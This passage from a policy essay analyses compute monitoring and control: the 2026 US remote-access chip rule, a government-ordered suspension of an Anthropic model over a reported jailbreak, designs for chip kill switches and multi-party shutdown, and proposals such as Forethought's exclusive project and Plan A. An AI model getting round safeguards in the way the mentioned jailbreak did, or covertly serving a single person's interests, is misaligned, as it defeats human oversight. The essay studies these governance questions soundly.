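12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips,

the figure that ChinaTalk also gives. At 34 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s could do a training run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is a fifth of the European reporting threshold and a fiftieth of the American one that lapsed. The rule also counts capacity rather than training, so a Chinese company that rents 800 chips only to run a finished model for its users comes under it too. The Bureau exempts chips that do nothing but run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos.

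The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for buyers that the government has approved in advance, but the official summary names only the other five countries.

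The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies may comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but must comply in the meantime. Some shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the trigger must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* adds that operators who neither get a licence nor drop their Chinese customers risk fines and criminal charges.

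The effects began before the first deadline. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026), which relies on the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia paused orders from data-centre operators in four of the five countries until the government explained how to get a licence. American-owned operators appeared to be exempt. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* says a cloud executive complained to the *Financial Times* that nobody knew how to apply.

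### How a customer check became a reason to refuse

Suppose a Japanese operator owns 2,000 H100s, rents 800 of them to a company in Singapore and wants to order more. Japan isn't on the list of five, so the operator's address doesn't trigger a licence requirement. But the supplier has to ask what the operator's customer checks have found, including who owns or controls each customer.

If the operator says the Singaporean company is training a model for a Chinese one, the supplier needs a licence. Holland & Knight explain that the Bureau counts this as access for the Chinese company, even though that company rents nothing itself. Splitting the 800 chips between two sites makes no difference if the sites work as a single pool. With 700 chips, the Singaporean company would be below the trigger and the supplier could go ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target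 Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that operators may now need to know who their customers' customers are, information that existing contracts may not entitle them to.

If the operator declines to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the silence more mildly, as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the supplier must resolve it before shipping. On either reading, an operator that keeps its customers' affairs private may not get its chips.

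The operator also cannot avoid the question by ordering the chips first and changing customers later. If it rents them to a Japanese company now and to a Chinese one next year, the operator itself will need a licence for the change, even though the chips never leave the building.

The Bureau decides each licence application case by case. It expects the rule to bring about a hundred more applications a year and, according to ChinaTalk, has not stated what factors it will consider. Applicants therefore can't guarantee themselves a licence by meeting a list of conditions, so by the distinction drawn above, the rule is a form of control over who may train. The Bureau may also be able to block applications without refusing them. ChinaTalk reports that it returned without action all of ByteDance and Alibaba's applications for 1.12 million H200 chips, which the companies wanted for their own data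 centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

In the scheme that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers, a check on a customer could lead to nothing more than a notice to the government. The American rule uses much the same questions about identity and ownership, but a customer can now lose access because of its answers. The supplier can no longer choose whom to supply, the operator can no longer choose its tenants, and the developer cannot train on those chips unless the Bureau agrees.

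An earlier American rule of 2026 went as far as allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms on which the Bureau considers exports of certain chips to China. Under the conditions in the Federal Register,

shipments of a chip to China and Macau ≤ 50 per cent of shipments of it for use in the United States.

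A company that sells 600,000 of a chip to American users may thus send up to 300,000 to China. The exporter must also show that making the Chinese chips won't take factory capacity away from American customers, and the Chinese buyer must run "rigorous" customer checks so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. The customer check is a condition of permission to export, and the ratio divides the supply between two countries, but neither determines which developers in the United States get chips.

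These rules show that customer checks can support central control, but they are weaker evidence that checks lead to it. The American government decided to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies in 2022, and only later added the questions about rented access, because companies were getting round that decision. The nearest American example of monitoring without a power to refuse is the 2023 duty to report large training runs. That duty never became a licensing requirement, although this is only one case and the duty lasted fifteen months before a new president revoked it.

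The rule may still make the market more concentrated. In the five countries, a local cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can buy if the exporter files reports. Mint suggests that the chips Chinese customers give up could go to American companies, which struggle to build enough data centres at home. The advantage comes from the exemption for companies with American headquarters, which the Bureau could have left out without losing any information about customers. The rule also doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent capacity there, according to ChinaTalk, which expects the government to clarify this.

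### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government sent the company a letter on 12 June 2026 ordering it to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

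The government didn't publish the order, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Department of Commerce had sent it. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and considered the weaknesses minor and also present in other companies' models. In a notice that Willison (2026) quotes, the company announced on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day. The suspension had lasted eighteen days.

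The legal basis is uncertain because the directive is secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security calls the breadth of this directive unprecedented, as it covered every foreign national in the world and models that had previously been free of export controls. If the Act was the basis, the directive formally required a licence that Anthropic didn't have.

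*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out a case for the government's approach and a case against it. Export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as goods. If officials believed that the jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical question afterwards. But the need to act quickly doesn't explain why the government kept its reasons secret or why, as Just Security notes, it singled out one company.

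So a government can exert a good deal of control over AI without monitoring compute. Commerce needed only a legal power, an address for its letter and a company that would obey it. It would have had all three without a chip register, FLOP reports or inspectors, so it is hard to argue that refusing to monitor compute keeps the leading American developers safe from the state.

The example is limited, however, because the order stopped people from using finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones, though its foreign staff couldn't use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to help. To stop a training run in the same way, the government would have to know about it. It could probably learn about runs at the few largest American companies from the news or by asking. But it couldn't have sent a similar letter to a developer it had never heard of, or to a Chinese company renting chips through an intermediary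 in Malaysia. Monitoring therefore adds more to a government's power over small, foreign or hidden developers than over those at the frontier.

The suspension also shows that a lack of information can make control cruder. The order applied only to foreigners, yet Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities that evening. Better customer checks might have let the company keep serving Americans, but they would also have given it a list of its users by nationality, which many users would dislike.

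### Whether the powers outlast their purpose

Critics of monitoring often accept that it differs from control but argue that it makes control more likely later. They point to function creep, in which an agency collects information for one purpose and then finds other uses for it. Sastry and colleagues, who favour some compute governance, take such worries seriously and list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks.

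The American rules of 2026 provide some evidence for function creep, but of legal powers rather than databases. In three years, and with no new statute, a restriction on shipping goods became a restriction on whom a foreign data centre may serve. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing power as a service was outside its export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau appears to have assumed then that it needed a new law. In November 2026 it acted without one. It now says that the phrase "for an entity" has covered some rented access since 2023, so companies that thought they were obeying the law may have been breaking it. Morrison Foerster call these claims about past deployments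 "contestable".

Information collected for monitoring may not last as long. A chip register goes out of date as owners sell and move their chips, so a future government that wanted to misuse it would have to keep updating it. The register would mainly save that government time in finding chip owners. Finding five companies with famous data centres would take almost no time anyway, but finding several hundred owners of mid-sized clusters could take months, during which they might object, sue or hide their machines.

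Switches in the chips are more worrying because they let the government stop a developer without having to enforce an order. In one design, the chip holds a key for verifying messages from the authority. Each message contains the chip's serial number and an end date, and the chip slows down or stops if the date passes without a new message. The authority can then halt a developer by not renewing, without persuading a court, a cloud provider or a local police force to act. It can also use the same switch for any purpose, including ones the designers would have opposed, and could change the purpose in an afternoon even though fitting the hardware takes years. A critic can therefore consistently accept reporting and oppose remote shutdown.

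Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a separate risk. A large developer might welcome a licence that its smaller rivals can't get, which is the danger Howard warned of, whereas a chip seller would prefer a regulator that refuses nobody. The politics of the November rule look more like the chip seller's case. The Commerce Department faced accusations of stalling a crackdown on smuggled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that Commerce now has to enforce. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce it, since the president has successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive.

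In both cases, discretion makes capture easier. If a law requires everyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report it, outsiders can see when an agency exempts a favoured company. If the agency instead decides a hundred cases a year without stating its reasons, outsiders can't tell which decisions are favours.

A 2023 forum essay against draconian measures objects that no known technique isolates dangerous uses of computing while preserving privacy. The exemption for recommender systems illustrates this problem. To know whether chips in Malaysia only rank videos or also train a language model, somebody has to inspect the work or trust the operator's declaration, and the rule relies on an online report. ChinaTalk notes that the largest data-centre company in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance,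 so a generous reading of the exemption could undo much of the rule. A strict reading would require the American government to examine what a foreign company computes.

The essay's objection is much stronger against rules that permit some uses and forbid others than against a duty that depends only on the amount of compute, which can be checked without reading the code. Controls that single out only dangerous work would interfere least with ordinary developers, but they also need the most intrusive monitoring.

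### Limits on the overseer

Sastry and colleagues answer these worries with safeguards. They would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, develop ways to verify facts without revealing secrets, and review the controls periodically. They would also limit what regulators may ask for, and they suggest procedures such as public consultation, whistleblower protection, court review and public reports on the agency's actions.

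The European threshold and the company-size tests in the American state laws are already narrow enough to exempt most developers. The November rule applies only to companies from certain countries, but its 760-chip trigger is low and the Secretary of Commerce can extend the list of places. A narrow scope does not protect people if officials can widen it just by issuing a notice.

Confidential verification of frontier training is still only a design, so a government that wants to check a run in detail today has to see information the developer would rather keep private.

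Shutdown that requires several parties is also a design. The details matter a great deal here, because the same cryptography can restrain an overseer or make it stronger. Suppose that five parties hold keys. If a run can start only when k of them agree, the number who can block it is

5 − k + 1.

If a training run needs approval from all five parties, any one of them can block it, whereas if it needs only three approvals, blocking it takes three refusals. Requiring several signatures to start a run therefore protects the public from a reckless developer, but the more signatures are required, the easier it is to stop an innocent one. To protect developers from the overseer, the rule must let runs proceed by default and require several signatures to stop one.

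How much this helps depends on how independent the parties are. Suppose each of the five has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper shutdown, and three signatures are required. If they decide independently, the chance of an improper shutdown is about 6 per cent. If all five answer to the same president and always vote together, it is 20 per cent, the same as with one key. Rival governments would be more independent than five agencies of one government, but they would also have their own reasons to refuse.

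Judicial review is easier to get in the EU than in the United States. A company that disagrees with the European Commission can go to the EU's courts. American export law offers much less recourse, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims. Secrecy weakens review further. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, so the company would have had difficulty showing a court that the concern was mistaken. A lawsuit would also probably take longer than eighteen days, which is a long time for a company to go without its best products. A duty to give reasons within a few days, even confidentially to a judge, would help more than a right to sue that takes a year to use.

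Congress has also put expiry dates on other surveillance powers, such as the collection of foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lapse unless legislators renew them. The 2018 export law has no such date. For monitoring, a legislature could require both the duty to report and the stored records to expire. An expiry date seems harder to apply to a switch already inside a million chips, unless the hardware stopped accepting the authority's commands after a certain day. Designers could build it that way, but the authority would have to agree before the chips were made.

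In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed the more general criterion that policy should not concentrate power in a few companies. The criterion is not binding, but it helps compare rules that collect the same information. The exemption for American buyers in the five countries does badly on it, because a Malaysian cloud company with the same customers and the same willingness to report has to wait for a licence. If the Bureau exempted any operator that passed the same ownership checks and filed the same monthly reports, it would know just as much about where the chips went, and the local company could keep competing.

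## Plans that combine monitoring with one developer or with many

A government that makes one project the only legal frontier developer has to stop everyone else from training frontier models. It can't stop training runs it doesn't know about, so it needs monitoring. Monitoring doesn't imply centralisation, though, because a government that knows about every large run can let all of them go ahead.

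Any workable plan for an exclusive project includes monitoring, so it is easy to assume, wrongly, that monitoring implies an exclusive project. If 30 governments monitored compute and 3 of them also enforced an exclusive project, all the exclusive projects would include monitoring, but only 10 per cent of the monitoring governments would have one. Even in those 3 countries, monitoring might not have caused the centralisation, because each government might have decided on the project first and started monitoring to protect it.

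Only enforced centralisation depends on monitoring. A company could become the sole frontier developer by outspending or buying its rivals, even if no government monitored compute. A government might also need little monitoring to enforce a monopoly, because few companies make the chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A government with authority over those few companies could send all new chips to one project by monitoring little more than their order books. The paper treats an international inspection agency and an American-led project to build AI as separate options, so a government could choose the first without the second.

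The MIRI draft agreement relies on monitoring to prevent all frontier AI development, while other plans rely on it to protect a single developer or to let about ten companies continue.

### What an exclusive project forbids

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational AGI consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a similar joint project, with certain advanced development illegal outside it. The paper adds that states are much more likely to agree to rules they can verify. Such a consortium would need monitoring both to persuade states to join and to catch anyone who trained a model outside it.

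Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* works out a similar idea in detail and includes a draft treaty. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would pay one or more companies to develop AGI. Other countries, including China, could join later.

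Members would ban frontier training outside the project. A member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the project approved and the member let overseers verify that it was not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. To remain "in good standing", a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and must not have attacked members. It would then receive a fraction of the profits and could buy access to some of the project's models. Members would exclude all other non-members from all AI-related trade.

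The fewer chips a country has, the easier it is to prove that no such run took place. On Heim and colleagues' assumptions, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 600,000 H100s for 90 days, or 150,000 for a year. Most countries could therefore satisfy the condition with an accurate count of their chips. Those with more chips would also have to show how they were used. But the project could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and at 10^25 FLOP a country with 6,000 H100s would also have to show how it used them.

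The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, when to deploy a model and how to enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so all nine together would have

52 + 15 = 67 per cent,

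which is barely over two-thirds. The United States could block any major decision, since everyone else together would have only 48 per cent, but it would need at least five other founders to pass one. The project would therefore centralise development while giving several governments some say over it.

Its data centres would be split, with half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Forethought thinks the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share.

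The main reason for the monopoly is that, once AI systems began to speed up AI research, a project without permitted rivals could slow down or pause for a few months without being overtaken. It could also put beneficial uses ahead of military ones. Forethought's author calls the proposal tentative, and worries that the project would make decisions more slowly and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

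A joint project doesn't have to exclude anyone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, pool their computing power to build competitive frontier models. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries. The project would add a developer to the market and would not need to monitor anyone else's training.

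At the other extreme, *5 plan a scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a single shared site, where monitoring participants becomes easy but governance becomes hard. Whoever physically controls the site has a great advantage, participants have a strong incentive to smuggle out what they learn, and it is unclear how they would settle disputes. Somebody would also still have to watch for chips elsewhere.

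### Racing, security and concentrated power

A single Western project would have no Western competitors to race against. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could race one another, and a government could slow a race between companies by regulating them. Competition also encourages companies to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research in order to look responsible.

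Merging Western developers into one project could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. If pooling their compute lengthened the lead from 6 months to 12, the project could pause for 6 months and still be 6 months ahead. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, and a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

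Davidson and Hadshar are similarly unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and probably better government help, so Forethought expects a monopoly to make model theft easier to prevent. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

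They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise to notice that a company is misusing its models or has secretly trained them to be loyal to one person, and a reason to expose it. Competition also forces developers to sell their best systems widely and cheaply. A single project would lack both pressures, and it would probably work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with it. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access, and could restrict the project's lobbying. But it could also repeal those rules, so they would be a less reliable constraint than the risk of going out of business that companies face if they ignore their competitors.

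They think the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. Their uncertainty seems justified, since most of their considerations have a plausible counterpart on the other side. Their best guess depends on how one weighs a higher risk of dictatorship against other dangers, which they admit is hard.

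One of their reasons for rejecting a merger is that a government could probably regulate the worst effects of racing between several companies, though it would need to know what they were training. If monitoring makes such regulation work, it removes one of the main arguments for a single project and could make centralised development less likely. It could also make centralised development more likely if the reports showed that the companies were racing dangerously despite the rules.

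### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, gives the most detailed plan for keeping many developers. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but is not listed as an author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the deal has to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. The two governments would first take control of the supply of new chips. They would tell the few companies that design and make them, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC, to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check.

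The governments would then look for the existing chips. Most are in data centres that are too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5 per cent of them. Owners would have to move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors could install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it.

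The remaining 1.5 per cent would be 300,000 of today's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for five runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on Heim and colleagues' assumptions. If the governments traced only 95 per cent, 1 million would be hidden. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government that hid 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. Plan A can therefore tolerate some hidden chips, because a secret project would also have to overtake legal developers with far more compute. A complete ban on frontier training could tolerate fewer, because no legal developers would be ahead of the secret one.

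The chip rules that Alexander lists in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cover the whole supply chain. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need further permission to resell. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyber-attack, and those that trained models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software in the chips would let either government halt them at any time. Until then, the governments could use cruder kill switches.

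Alexander reports that the verification technology would take one to two years to prepare. Ansari cites a longer estimate, which allows several more years for installation. If the longer estimate is right, the governments would have to rely on human inspectors for much of the period in which the plan is supposed to prevent a race.

The plan would mostly exempt ordinary computers. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan would allow tradable limits on production or a redesign of the chips so that they could not train AI. Monitoring could therefore spread beyond data centres, though Alexander does not expect production to grow that much before the mid-2030s without an economic boom caused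 by AI.

Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would continue to train and sell models inside the licensed data centres. Each model would have to stay below a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the most gifted people and use them to work on alignment for around ten years.

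They could not pause indefinitely, because the treaty might collapse, as several arms-control agreements have, and because better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous training possible in a university laboratory.

### About ten companies under two governments

Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, but the governments would not search computers for existing ones. In place of open weights, companies would have to publish the research behind each model, so that any other company with the same amount of compute could build something comparable. Countries that joined would receive a share of the chips. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading company.

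Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, had about 35 per cent as much compute as OpenAI, the largest, at the end of 2025. At least five companies, all of them American, therefore already met the 25 per cent test. The plan would double that number and spread the companies over more countries.

The projection also leaves room for a dominant leader. If the other nine companies each had exactly a quarter of its compute, the leader's share of the total for the ten would be

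1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.25) ≈ 31 per cent.

OpenAI's share among the five was about 28 per cent. The published research and the common ceiling would matter more than the number of companies, because they would stop the leader from turning extra compute into a much better model.

The table compares Plan A with Forethought's project on the four outcomes called centralisation.

| Outcome | Forethought's project | Plan A |
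|---|---|---|
| Centralised development | Yes above 10^27 FLOP, apart from runs the project approves | No |
| Market concentration | Depends on how many companies the project hires | About ten large developers by 2035, if the projection is right |
| Physical consolidation | Half the project's compute in the United States, half in other founding countries | Chips move to licensed data centres in several countries |
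| Central control | The founding members, with 52 per cent of votes held by the United States | The American and Chinese governments, either of which can halt the chips |

Plan A would spread development among several companies but concentrate control over it. Ten companies could compete on price and service, but none could exceed the ceiling or buy chips without a licence. Companies in the other countries would depend on two foreign governments. Alexander describes those countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that would follow the rules in exchange for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

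Even people who want AI development to slow down disagree about whether research should be published. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement, one person feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous system on modest hardware. This commenter wanted only researchers with security clearance to share advanced ideas, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know about any such algorithm and could each run it in secret. One Plan A author added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would also give an advantage to the few companies and officials allowed to know. Whether research is published or restricted therefore affects how dispersed AI development is, even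 if chips are monitored in the same way.

### Scott Alexander's estimate of the burden

Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulations are. His own first guess was from the 40th to the 75th. A chip expert he consulted guessed from the 20th to the 95th, and the estimate from the AI model Claude Fable was from the 60th to the 97th. These are guesses about rank, so they don't show how much heavier the regulatory burden is at the 95th percentile.

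He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a 5 per cent rise would cancel about seven weeks of the fall. He compares chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and guard their stock. A month's supply still costs $14. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but most other people are unaffected.

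The comparison is a good argument that governments can inspect a supply chain without watching everyone. It is less useful as a guide to central control, because no foreign government can shut down every Xanax factory, and few other businesses would stop if those factories did. Halting AI would have far wider effects if much of the economy came to depend on it.

Alexander also points out that the people who call Plan A a dystopia did not complain when the American government adopted customer checks, security requirements and laboratory tests for chips in January 2026. But these rules are conditions on exporting certain chips to China, whereas Plan A would cover every buyer, so a critic could object to Plan A and accept these rules without being inconsistent.

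He also expects that, without a deal, one company would win the race and then either merge gradually with its government or fight it for control. Plan A would at least slow this down and give legislatures and the public time to respond. This argument is a fair reply to anyone who treats the current situation as dispersed and stable. But it depends on how likely a single company is to win, and the estimates for 2025 show several developers of broadly similar size.

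He is less optimistic than the AI Futures Project that governments would adopt the whole plan. A government could ban open-weight models, which gives it more control, and leave out the duty to publish research, which disperses development. Having companies in several countries might not help ordinary users much, because the United States could order foreign companies to block American customers, and in his view such companies always comply. He considers the loss of open-weight models a real drawback, though he thinks they may disappear anyway. The most recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion.

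### Who decides, and who can read what people ask

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Plan A has detailed methods for making compute visible and for destroying it, but hardly any procedure for deciding what companies may do with it. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on a model that can learn from experience while in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until China agrees to a ban in both countries.

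The critic objects that a treaty is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, for example, is meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. With two main parties, it is also hard to see who could have the deciding vote, since neither would want to give it to a third country. Until the two governments agree on who decides, each one's last resort is to halt the other's chips, expecting retaliation.

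The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The critic thinks the analogy is weak because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous. A government might also use the switch in an unrelated dispute, especially if its own economy relied less on AI. Suppose each government had a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the other. The chance that at least one would do so within ten years is

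1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent.

The threat of retaliation should make the annual chance smaller, but either government acting alone would be enough.

An author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author thinks open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even without one. That may be true of the danger from AI itself, but it doesn't address the critic's more practical point that governments will hesitate to give a rival power over their economies before they know how the two sides will settle disagreements.

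The other main objection is about the privacy of people who use AI. Plan A monitors inference as well as training, and according to the critique, the equipment would give governments physical access to readable text passing through the data centres. If businesses and politicians do most of their work with AI, an official with that access could see most of that work.

The plan includes "zero data retention" for consumers, meaning that companies do not store what they type. Alexander presents this as an improvement because OpenAI staff already review some worrying conversations and discuss whether to tell the police. But according to the critique, the plan caps the computing power offered on these terms at 100,000 H100-equivalents. A further 100 million would offer this privacy only with some probability, and up to 100 billion would not offer it at all. If all the caps were reached, full protection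 would cover about one-millionth of the total. The critique adds that the plan has elaborate means to keep a government in the compute deal but few to make it honour the privacy rule.

One commenter thought Plan A was no worse for privacy than the likely alternative, since the American government can already, in theory, obtain conversations held on commercial servers, and companies in several countries could compete by offering stronger protection. Another replied that direct access to the hardware would be a substantial escalation from demanding records from a company. This seems right, because a company can at least contest a demand. The second commenter also defended open-weight models because a mid-sized business can run one on its own machines, and because people who rarely need that option still benefit from having it.

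An author responded that Plan A would still work acceptably without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private use. If so, monitoring training does not require the most intrusive provisions. But another commenter expected that, without the ban, terrorists would use open models to create pandemics. An author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought that defences might improve enough by then to prevent the worst outcomes.

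### Whether every plan has a copy that concentrates power

A commenter on the critique argued more generally that any plan that deals with the dangers of AI and avoids concentrating power has an otherwise identical version in which the governments and companies carrying it out take the power for themselves. Plan A without the privacy rule is one example. The commenter argued that these governments and companies would always do better under the second version, so they would choose it. The commenter concluded that only Plan S, a much longer halt to AI development that the scenario also describes, could avoid concentrated power.

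The argument assumes that those in charge can agree on how to divide the power they take. The American and Chinese governments might both like to read their citizens' conversations, but neither would want the other to gain a decisive advantage. Courts, voters and companies left out of the arrangement could also resist. The argument also applies to almost every public institution. Tax officials could keep the money they collect, for instance, but in many countries other institutions make that difficult. The argument applies to a halt as well, since a government could ban AI development for everyone else and continue its own in secret.

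Plan A's safeguards differ in how easily a government could remove them. A promise not to retain data can end without users noticing. A duty to publish research can also end, but nobody can take back what companies have already published. Chips in other countries are harder to recover, but if the two governments can halt them remotely, their location protects the host country less than it appears to. The plan would disperse power more reliably if the host countries had some control over whether the chips are halted.

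An author replied to the commenter that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, is far better than one dictator. The author added that the group had tried hard to reduce this concentration and thought most other plans would do worse. The commenter doubted that smaller democracies would have much influence, because China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it.

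A reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that a government takeover of the AI companies could also lead to a single project. American politicians competing to look tough on unpopular companies might find a takeover simpler than a treaty. The reader argued that a government would not leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed the technology was near and dangerous enough to justify a deal with China. In this argument, fear of the technology leads to both the monitoring and the takeover.

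### American proposals short of a treaty

Other 2026 proposals would let the United States prepare to slow AI development without first making a deal with China. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August article on the Institute for Progress's proposals, describes measures that should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. They should also not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

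Several of the measures concern verification. IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. The consortium would coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre and offer prizes, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation would fund research. These proposals would make a later treaty easier to check, but they do not require developers to merge or seek permission to train. The data centre could later serve as a model for Plan A's licensed sites or for an exclusive project.

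IFP also wants to extend the American lead to give the country more time. Davidson and Hadshar considered a merger as one way to get such a lead, but a government could also pursue a lead while leaving the companies separate. It is uncertain whether the companies would use the extra time to slow down, because they would still be competing with each other.

The AI Futures Project also lists smaller steps. One, which the LessWrong critic welcomed, is to limit the gap between the models companies use internally and those they offer the public. Howard had warned that such a gap lets insiders pull further ahead. To enforce the limit, regulators would have to know about unreleased models, so in this case more monitoring would help spread access to AI.

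IFP's twelfth recommendation is that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the cooperation of the countries they watch. This would let the United States estimate what a rival was training even if treaty negotiations failed. It would not give the agencies power to license developers, but it would be harder to oversee than a public register, because the owners of the chips might never learn what the agencies had recorded and could not correct it.

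## What nuclear and chemical inspection regimes show

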